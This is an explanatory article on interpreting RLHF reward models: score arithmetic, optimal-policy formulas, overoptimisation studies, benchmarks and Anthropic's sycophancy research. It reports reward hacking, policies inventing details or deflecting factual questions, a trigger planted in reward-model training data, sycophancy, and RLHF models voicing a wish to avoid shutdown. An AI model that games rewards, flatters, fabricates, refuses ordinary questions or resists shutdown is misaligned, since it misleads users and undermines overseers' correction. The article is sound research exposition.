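# Interpreting the reward model in RLHF: what it can reveal about the behaviour that training rewards

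## Reward models and how their scores shape behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgements of their answers. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in ordinary text, which is a different skill from answering a question well. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. Developers collect many of these choices and use them to train a network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would pick. The reward model gives each answer a single number, its score. Developers then train the language model, called the policy in this role, to produce answers that score highly.

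In that second stage, the human judgements reach the policy only through the score. If a property of an answer raises its score relative to otherwise similar answers to the same prompt, training pushes the policy towards that property, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. Interpreting a reward model means identifying these properties, called incentives, either by studying its scores systematically or by studying the numbers the network computes to produce them.

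### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard example of the pipeline is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe its three training steps in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, they hired 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked several machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. The third step needed no human labels. The policy answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusted the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

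Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many. Developers can repeat the last two steps, training the reward model and then the policy, with fresh comparisons of the new policy's answers. But most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the supervised models trained in the first step. Because the policy keeps changing during training, a reward model has to score a different population of answers from the one it learned from.

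Human choices are also noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI paper, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used much the same pipeline to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers gave labellers detailed instructions and monitored them throughout, but the labellers still agreed with them on only 77% of a sample of comparisons. The researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

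### What a score means

The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers to one prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is about 82%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 points gives about 95%.

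Training works from people's choices back to the scores. For each comparison, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$, which is small when the chosen answer has the higher score and large when it has the lower one. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the person picked A and 1.70 if they picked B. Minimising the loss over all the comparisons raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones, by amounts that fit how often people pick each kind.

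The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both, making them 12.0 and 10.5, leaves the prediction at 82%. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that two reward functions imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by a quantity that depends on the prompt alone. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and developers set it where they like. Stiennon's team, for instance, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

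A reward model creates incentives through differences between its scores for answers to the same prompt. A score of 3 on a cooking question and a score of 1 on a tax question therefore do not show that the first answer is better. A reward model could also add five points whenever the prompt is polite without creating any incentive, since the policy does not choose its prompts. The cleanest way to measure an incentive is with a counterfactual pair, two answers to the same prompt that differ, as far as possible, in only one property.

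### Where the score comes from

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. Modern language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each token, the network holds a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to a running total called the residual stream. The output layer of an ordinary language model predicts the next token by converting the final total into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

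To make a reward model, developers take that output layer off and put a single weight vector $w$ in its place. With $h$ for the final activations at the last token, the score is

$$r = w \cdot h + b,$$

that is, each activation times its weight, all added up, plus a constant $b$. With three activations (2, −1, 0.5) and weights (0.5, 1, 2), the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Real models have far more. The open reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, from the developer Skywork, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token. The constant $b$ is the same for every answer, so it drops out of every comparison.

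A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a vector such as $w$ picks out a direction in that space. Moving the final activations along $w$ changes the score, while moving them at right angles to $w$ leaves it exactly where it was. This makes $w$, the reward direction, an obvious place to start looking inside. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, builds everything around it. Because the residual stream is a sum, the score is a sum too:

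$$r = w \cdot h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\text{layers}} \big( w \cdot \text{attention} + w \cdot \text{MLP} \big) + b,$$

where $h_{\text{embed}}$ is what the stream contains before the first layer. For the Skywork model this gives 65 terms plus the constant, and each term is the direct contribution of one component to the score. It is exact arithmetic, but it has a catch that Nadaf stresses. Later layers read what earlier ones wrote, so the term belonging to a component and the change in score that would follow from removing that component are different quantities.

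Other directions can represent properties of the text, and the simplest tool for finding them is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from one layer for texts with and without some property, such as flattery, and fit a weight vector whose product with the activations separates the two groups. If the vector also separates texts it was not fitted on, that layer contains information about flattery in a simple form. A probe alone can't show whether the score depends on that information. One check is to measure the angle between the property's direction and the reward direction. A stronger check is to add the property's direction to the activations and see whether the score changes.

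### How a score difference becomes a habit

Policy training does not maximise the score alone. The usual objective, for a policy π that starts from a model π₀, is

$$\text{average score under } \pi \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's current probability and its probability at the start. The number β sets how strong the penalty is. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

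This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy gives an answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z} \, \pi_0(y) \, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take each answer's starting probability, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and renormalise. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of it. Solve the formula for $r$ and put the result into the objective, which then becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on the policy. The second is at its best when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

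Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a belief update, with the starting model as the prior and the score as the evidence. They also point out that without the penalty, the optimal policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring answer, even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly.

The formula shows how a small incentive can have a large effect. Suppose 5 in every 100 answers from the starting model contain some property, such as a compliment to the user, and the property adds 1 point to the score, all else equal. At β = 0.5, each answer with the compliment is weighted by an extra factor of $e^{2}$, about 7.4. The 5 answers then have a total weight of 37, against 95 for the rest, so their share rises from 5% to about 28%. At β = 0.2, the factor is $e^{5}$, about 148, and the share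 is about 89%. The factor depends on the ratio of the score difference to β. A tenth of a point at β = 0.05 therefore has the same effect as a full point at β = 0.5, so a bias that looks negligible in a table of scores can still show up in a large share of the policy's answers.

"All else equal" means that, apart from the property's effect, answers with and without it have the same distribution of scores, which is rarely exactly true. The result also depends on the starting model. If one in a million of its answers has the property, that share rises to only about 0.015% at β = 0.2, and if none do, it stays at zero. Real training runs only approximate π*, which is the result of perfect optimisation.

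Solving the formula for $r$ also gives the score in terms of the policy's own probabilities, and the unknown $Z$ cancels when two answers are compared. Rafailov and colleagues used this to train a policy directly on human comparisons, which they call direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO fits the same kind of preferences without training a separate reward model, so there is none to inspect.

Best-of-N sampling also uses a reward model, but without training the policy. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If 5% of answers contain the compliment, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 56%, so best-of-16 cannot push its frequency above 56% however highly the reward model scores it. The divergence from the starting model is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Researchers like the method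 because it lets them test a reward model's influence with little compute.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and optimising hard for a proxy tends to make it a poor measure of its target, an effect known as Goodhart's law. In RLHF this leads to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Overoptimisation overlaps with reward hacking, which means gaining a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

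Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of overoptimization. Collecting enough human judgements to trace the whole process would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, with best-of-N and with PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

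The proxy score went on climbing, roughly in proportion to $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score climbed, peaked and came down. Two formulas fitted it well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - c \log d),$$

with constants $a$ and $c$ fitted separately for each method. Under the first formula the gold score peaks at $d = a/2c$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The team chose the best-of-N formula on data up to N = 1,000 and then checked it at N = 60,000, where it held, so this was a real prediction and not only a curve through known points.

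Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger policies did not overoptimise more than smaller ones. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the drift penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

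Their explanation for the fall is relevant to any bias in a reward model. If the proxy were just the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise, but the gold score would still rise. A fall therefore needs another cause, and they suspect it is mostly that the policy starts producing outputs for which the proxy's rules of thumb no longer hold. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is better, and the policy then writes at a length where this is no longer true. They had seen policies do this in other experiments.

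The design cannot detect errors in the gold model, which is itself a reward model whose labels count as the truth. If people reward flattery and the gold model has learned to reward it too, a flattering policy scores well on both curves. Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and what people really want as their main limitation.

The study used GPT-3 models, and later work has changed parts of its account. Overoptimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fitted policies trained directly on comparisons, as in DPO, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. In that paper, correcting for answer length did not eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

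The role of data is also clearer. Gao's team had found no tidy law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They derive, and then largely confirm, that the best achievable gold gain grows like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)},$$

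where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. The idea behind it is simple. Picking the best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve gains about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$, and $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ answers to pick from. Returns on data are therefore very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The permitted drift should grow no faster than $\log M$, or the policy starts to exploit the proxy's errors. For the smallest proxy a plain $\log M$ fitted about as well. The experiments also reweighted a fixed pool of answers and trained no policy, so the law still needs a test in real RLHF. For mitigation, Aouad and colleagues point to earlier work on combining several reward models and on deliberately pessimistic scores, both of which lessen the damage.

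### What the benchmarks measure

Developers mostly choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. The first such benchmark, RewardBench (2024), has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, divided into chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model gets a point when it scores the better answer higher. RewardBench soon became less useful for comparing the best reward models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), higher RewardBench results among these models correlated with worse policies after RLHF.

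*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. It covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, keeping to the topic, and ties. Outside the ties group, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing yields 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original.

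This kind of accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, not on the size of its lead, even though $e^{r/\beta}$ magnifies that lead. A reward model could add half a point for every compliment without losing accuracy on items where all the answers are equally polite. The ties group partly remedies this by including questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on these only if the score gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gaps among the right ones.

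The new benchmark predicts best-of-N performance much better than it predicts the results of training. Across 113 reward models, its scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of best-of-16 answers. Malik and colleagues also ran PPO with 17 reward models. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the top scorers hardly helped, because they were built from a different base model than the policy was. The researchers recommend training one's own reward model with a leading model's recipe, since the leading model itself may suit a different policy.

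## Why the reward model is worth interpreting

Benchmark accuracy shows how often a reward model ranks answers correctly, but not why it ranks them that way. Finding out why takes effort that could go into testing the finished policy, so researchers need a reason to study the reward model. They usually give five, each of which holds only under certain conditions. A developer can examine the reward model before any policy exists, and one fault in it can affect every policy trained on its score. Its output is a single number, and its training data come in pairs that are ready to compare. Finally, benchmark accuracy covers only the answers in the test, while training moves the policy towards other answers.

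### Reward functions in gridworlds and Atari games

Interpreting learned rewards is an older idea than RLHF-trained chatbots. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) made what they believed was the first attempt to apply neural-network interpretability to a reward function. Researchers usually checked a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy did, but if the policy failed, the fault could lie in either the reward or the policy's training. Michaud and his colleagues also suspected that goals are simpler than the means of reaching them. They borrowed an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city can't predict any single turn but can predict where the car will end up. They reasoned that policies would grow more complicated as they became more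 capable, while human goals mostly would not, so the reward function should become the easier of the two to understand.

One of their small test cases was a gridworld, an image of 11 by 11 pixels, in which an agent had to reach a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 for reaching the block and 0 otherwise. The team trained a network to predict this reward from the images before and after each move. They then computed saliency maps, which show how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. The network depended almost entirely on the "after" image, although the true rule needs the "before" image to locate the goal. The team guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is. They confirmed this with hand-made images. The output was close to 1 when they deleted the goal block,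 and close to 0 when they put blocks in both corners and the agent on one of them.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward depended mostly on the score display, which updates immediately. Breakout updates its score display one step later, too late to help with the prediction, so the reward learned for that game depended on the ball instead.

These wrong rules did less harm than one might expect. In a gridworld with goals in both corners, the learned reward was very inaccurate, yet a policy trained on it did about as well as one trained on the true reward. In Seaquest with the score display removed, a policy trained on the learned reward still scored 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. Saliency maps treat every change in output as equally important, even though multiplying all rewards by a large constant leaves the best policy unchanged, while swapping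 the rewards of the best and second-best states can change it a lot. In RLHF, the scale does matter because of the drift penalty. Michaud and colleagues concluded that their methods flag many irrelevant differences. They also warned that the methods could give a false sense of security, because they can reveal problems but aren't guaranteed to.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, went after the irrelevant differences. Many reward functions lead to the same best policy, so they searched among equivalent ones for the simplest and plotted that. Their search used potential shaping, which adds to the reward of each step the quantity

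$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the step, γ is a discount factor below 1 and Φ is any function of the state. Over an episode these terms cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, which the policy cannot influence. Jenner and Gleave chose Φ to make the rewards as close to zero as possible, or as smooth as possible over time.

When the researchers complicated a simple gridworld reward by hand, the method recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from preference comparisons stayed noisy after simplification. The goal was often a little easier to see, but neither the raw nor the simplified version was easy to understand. In a second task, driving a car up a hill, the researchers thought the remaining noise reflected errors in the learned reward fairly accurately. Shaping can also make a reward easier or harder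 to learn from, so the policies that training produces may differ even when the optimal policies are the same.

The method is of little use for a reward model that scores a whole answer at once. Each episode then has only one step, so if the potential is zero at the end, shaping just subtracts the same amount from every answer to a given prompt, which doesn't affect comparisons between them.

Interpreting the reward model behind an RLHF-trained language model was still an open problem around the start of 2023, and so little had been done that typing in texts and looking at the scores would have been a sensible first project. Researchers had built their tools for models that generate text. Nadaf points out that the standard tools end by projecting activations onto the vocabulary, an output that reward models lack. Work has since picked up. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in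 Reward Models* (2026) cites contrastive explanations of scores and two studies with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a large dictionary of features. But the subject remains a side topic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a book-length survey of interpretability for AI safety, doesn't mention reward models in any of its headings.

### Catching a fault before it spreads

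Training a policy is expensive, so checking the reward model first can save money and trouble. But this early check can only find faults in how the reward model scores texts that already exist or that someone thinks to write.

An experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, shows both the value and the limits of an early check. They built one reward model on a Qwen base model and one on a Llama base model, using training comparisons from the same pool, and matched the two at 79.8% accuracy on held-out comparisons. They then trained Qwen and Llama policies against each reward model. They asked the trained policies 300 ordinary factual questions, and also asked them about roughly 300 studies, laws, novels and companies that do not exist, where the honest answer is that the policy cannot verify them.

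| Policy | Reward model | Invents details | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none yet | 83% | 10% |
| Llama | none yet | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

The choice of reward model affected behaviour much more than the choice of policy did. Policies from both families kept inventing details when trained with the Qwen reward model. With the Llama reward model, they mostly stopped answering and typically explained how to look up the answer. This is good evidence that one reward model can lead different policies to the same habit, although the models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters.

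An early check would have caught the first habit. On answers written before this training, the Qwen reward model already scored invented specifics above honest uncertainty, by 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations for the two families. But a check of the Qwen policy's early answers would have missed the Llama reward model's bias towards deflection over invention. The model scored the two equally on those answers and favoured deflection, by about half a standard deviation, only on answers written after training.

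Both reward models also scored sycophantic answers, those that adopted a user's wrong suggestion, about the same as other answers. Training left the policies about as sycophantic as before. A list of a reward model's faults should therefore separate the bad habits it fails to penalise, which can persist through training, from those it rewards, which training makes more common.

The policy may learn an incentive only weakly, even when the reward model does reward it. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), researchers added examples to a reward model's training data that favoured a certain kind of answer when a document in the prompt contained a trigger. The reward model learned this preference clearly, with a score gap of 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another. The corresponding measure in the trained policy was only 0.08 and 0.12, or 17–23% as large. The paper treats this loss as consistent with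 the drift penalty. A weaker penalty could allow the policy to learn more of the preference, so the percentages are specific to this set-up.

A reward model's faults can also come from the state of its raters or from the language model it started from. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) derives theoretically how a systematic shift in the raters' state would affect the reward model and then change the odds of different answers, but the size of this effect in real systems is unknown. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some biases to the starting language model. Two teams with different comparison data could therefore get the same fault by starting from the same model.

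### One number and ready-made pairs

A reward model produces one number per answer, so a researcher knows which output to explain. With a language model, the researcher first has to choose among the probabilities it produces for every token in its vocabulary at every position.

But that number comes without reasons. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, lists interpretability as a weakness of scalar rewards and a strength of written critiques. A simple output also does not mean that the network producing it is simple. The airport example works because the destination is much simpler than the route, but a reward model for RLHF is nearly a complete language model and can be as large as the policy it trains, so there is little reason to expect its workings to be simpler than the policy's.

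Preference data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, so researchers don't have to invent contrasting examples. But the two answers usually differ in many ways at once. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also warns that reward models may pick up biases from accidental patterns in these pairs. It therefore constructs counterfactual pairs and compares the reward model's choices with people's.

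Wang and colleagues found useful contrasts another way, using two larger reward models as their standard of true quality. They picked 228 pairs in which both answers were about equally good by that standard, but the reward model under study scored them very differently. The high-scoring answers tended to have more formatting, bulleted key points, closing summaries, lists of resources and disclaimers. The team then used fixed rules to remove eight such behaviours from the trained policies' answers and scored the answers again. The removed behaviours explained only 6–30% of the score gain that was not matched by a gain in true quality. Adding a rough estimate of the effect of length raised this to at most half. The rest must come from something harder to remove, such as the invented details.

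### Low error, high accuracy and a bad policy

A reward model can have a small average error and still lead to a very bad policy. Suppose the reward model correctly gives ordinary answers a score of 0, but gives +4 to one answer in a million that should score −4. The average error over the starting model's answers is eight millionths of a point, and random test pairs would almost never reveal it. But at β = 0.2, the optimal policy multiplies the weight of the bad answer by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and that answer then makes up 99.8% of the output. True quality falls from 0 to almost −4, and this shortfall against the best available policy is called regret.

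The example depends on a weak drift penalty. At β = 1 the factor is only 55, and the bad answer stays extremely rare. A real training run would also have to sample the answer before reinforcing it. Low error on a set of answers therefore limits regret only while the policy stays close to those answers.

Accuracy also leaves out how quickly a policy can learn from the score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through reward variance, the spread of scores among the policy's own answers to a prompt:

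$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two answers drawn independently from the policy. If the policy's likely answers all score about the same, $V$ is small and training has little to go on. Their main theorem states that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, whether one measures the true reward or the reward model's score, is at least

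$$T \geq C\,V^{-1/3},$$

with $V$ taken for the starting policy and averaged over the training prompts. The factor $C$ depends on the size of the gain, the drift penalty, the length of answers and the network. Cutting $V$ by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. The theorem covers ordinary language models, but it assumes bounded rewards, exact gradients and infinitely small training steps.

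Two further results use a simpler "tabular" policy, in which every possible answer has its own adjustable weight. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to improve true quality, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which it improves quickly. The accurate model ranks every answer correctly but gives the likely answers nearly equal scores, while the inaccurate one gives a high score to one very good answer and gets nearly everything else wrong. There are also pairs of reward models where each works better for a different starting policy. These theorems prove that such cases exist but don't show how common they are. Razin and colleagues stress that accuracy is still desirable, since it usually makes reward hacking less likely. For best-of-N sampling, where only the ranking matters, a perfectly accurate reward model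 is always optimal.

Experiments with real language models used a strong reward model as a proxy for true quality. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy was trained on several weaker reward models and on a perfectly accurate one whose score gaps had been deliberately shrunk. Training on the perfectly accurate model improved true quality much more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset. The negative sign means little, because there were only a handful of reward models and one was built to show that accuracy alone is not enough.

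Another comparison in the same experiment shows more directly what accuracy tests miss. The reward model trained only on the standard dataset was right on 76% of that dataset's pairs but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. The one trained only on the policy's pairs was right on 63% of the dataset's pairs and 66% of the policy's. Reward models that did well on the dataset but badly on the policy's answers were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) had already found, in a synthetic setting, only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. Policies trained on similarly accurate reward models could perform quite differently.

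The theory supports the claim that two reward models with the same accuracy can reward different things, so somebody has to find out what each one rewards. It does not show that this requires looking inside the network. A developer can estimate reward variance by sampling answers and scoring them, and can measure accuracy on the policy's own answers if somebody labels them.

### Why not just test the policy?

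Users interact with the policy, not the reward model, so it seems natural to test the policy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, recommends reading logs of what the policy does. When a policy games its reward, the reward rises, so the training curve looks like success. In the guide's example, a search agent's logs contained a lot of searching that did not improve accuracy.

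Logs of a policy's outputs are strong evidence of what it does, but they don't show whether a fault comes from the preference comparisons, the reward model or the training algorithm. Each needs a different repair. Tests of the policy also cover only the behaviours that the testers thought of. Studying the reward model can suggest others to test for, even before the expensive run that trains the policy.

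Interpreting the reward model can't replace testing the trained policy. Incentives in the reward model reach the policy in weakened form or not at all, and the policy may learn something other than what the score rewards. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises testing a trained policy independently of its reward model and checking any answers that score unusually high but have weak independent support. A suspected incentive also needs to be tested this way, since its effect can only be seen in a trained policy.

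### Verifiers, rubrics and graders

Training now uses other kinds of reward as well as learned scalar scores. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses RLHF alongside two alternatives. With verifiable rewards, typically in mathematics and coding, a program checks the answer, for instance against a known solution. With rubrics, a language model marks the answer against written criteria, and the marks add up to a reward.

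Some developers have dropped the reward model completely. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training only on tasks that a program can check, which avoided using a reward model whose noise might have dominated the training signal. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a mixture of methods for a more general model. Rules check logic and code, model-based verifiers check science and mathematics, and a language model with a rubric grades research reports. For tasks without a checkable answer, the team trained a generative reward model that compares each answer with a fixed reference. They used preference pairs and a loss similar to the one for scalar reward models. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as further signs that rubrics, generative graders and programmatic checks matter in large-scale training. These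 few reports are not enough to establish how much any company's training still depends on a learned scalar, and they don't cover OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The change weakens the case for studying scalar reward models, but the graders that replace them are often trained on human preferences too. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses pairwise preferences to train both the model that writes the rubric and the judge that applies it. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains the rubric writer in a similar way, rewarding rubrics that rank the report people preferred above the one they rejected. If people favour flattering answers, a grader trained this way can learn to favour them too. Checking answers with a program avoids this problem, but nobody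 has a program that checks whether advice is tactful or an essay is good.

Counterfactual pairs work on any grader that produces a score or a verdict, but the arithmetic of the reward direction does not apply to a grader that writes out its verdict in words, because no single weight vector turns its activations into a score. However, part of the reward is then in plain language. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* counts rubrics, prompts, thresholds and the rules for combining marks as parts of the reward function, and recommends documenting all of them and logging generated rubrics for later audits.

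### What outsiders can inspect

The companies behind the most widely used assistants do not publish the reward models used to train them. Outside researchers therefore study open-weight reward models, and what they find may not apply to the private ones. The two reward models in the Qwen and Llama experiment had the same accuracy and were trained on comparisons from the same pool, yet one led to invention and the other to deflection. A bias found in an open reward model is a reason to look for it in a company's own model, but only weak evidence that the company's model has it.

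Outsiders can also study the policy at different stages of training, if the developer publishes those versions. Wang and colleagues did this for three open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. The share of answers with heavy formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training, then stayed flat during a final stage with verifiable rewards. But all three models used DPO for preference training, so there was no separate reward model to examine. For the leading commercial assistants, outsiders have neither the reward model nor the intermediate versions of the policy, and depend on what the companies choose to report.

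## Sycophancy in Anthropic's preference models

Anthropic was an early exception to this secrecy. In 2022 and 2023 it published studies of its own reward models, which it calls preference models. The studies examined an unwanted incentive towards sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. They analysed scores and outputs but not activations. The models are long out of date, but researchers still use the same tests and debate the explanation Anthropic's researchers proposed, that people's choices between answers train models to flatter users.

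### Questions written by a language model

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, used language models to write test questions, including some on sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) reused the sycophancy questions and described their format in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Each prompt opens with a short biography in which an imaginary user states an opinion about politics, philosophy or research on language processing. The user then asks a question on the same subject and offers two answers, A and B, one of which agrees with the opinion. The test needs no correct answer, because a model that ignores the biography should side with the user about half the time. A rate well above 50% suggests sycophancy.

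This format also works for a preference model. A researcher can add each answer letter to the prompt, score both versions and count how often the letter that agrees with the user scores higher. The two texts differ by a single token, so they are nearly a counterfactual pair. But real assistants rarely answer with one letter, and a preference model may treat a full paragraph differently.

Perez and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF to be helpful tended to side with the user, and suspected that flaws in human preferences were responsible. They also reported that RLHF made models more likely to express a wish to avoid being shut down.

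If a preference model scores "I would rather not be shut down" above the opposite statement, training will tend to make the first statement more common in the policy's answers. This doesn't show that the preference model or the policy wants anything. Raters may have liked answers that sound warm or eager to help, such as "I'd like to go on helping you". To learn whether the policy's behaviour matches its words, researchers would have to test the policy in a situation where it could resist being shut down.

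### What people's choices rewarded

A year later, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) published the first thorough test of the suspicion about human preferences, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They began by showing that sycophancy also occurs outside multiple-choice questions, testing five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. GPT-4 did so least often, on 42%.

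They then turned to the comparisons that Anthropic had used to train its preference models. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 properties, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the human choice from these labels:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

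Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of property $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the property matters when all the others are equal. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a sum of 23 readable terms in place of the difference between two scores.

The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, and a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. So a short list of properties predicts human choices about as well as a large network does, although this doesn't prove that the network relies on the same properties.

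Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer was preferred, though an authoritative tone predicted this more strongly in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being preferred, but no single property changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

Even a preference six points above chance can change the policy considerably. A reward model that reproduced a 56% preference exactly would score answers with the property about 0.24 points higher, because σ(0.24) is about 0.56. By the formula for the optimal policy, at β = 0.2 that difference would raise the property's share of answers from 5% to about 15%.

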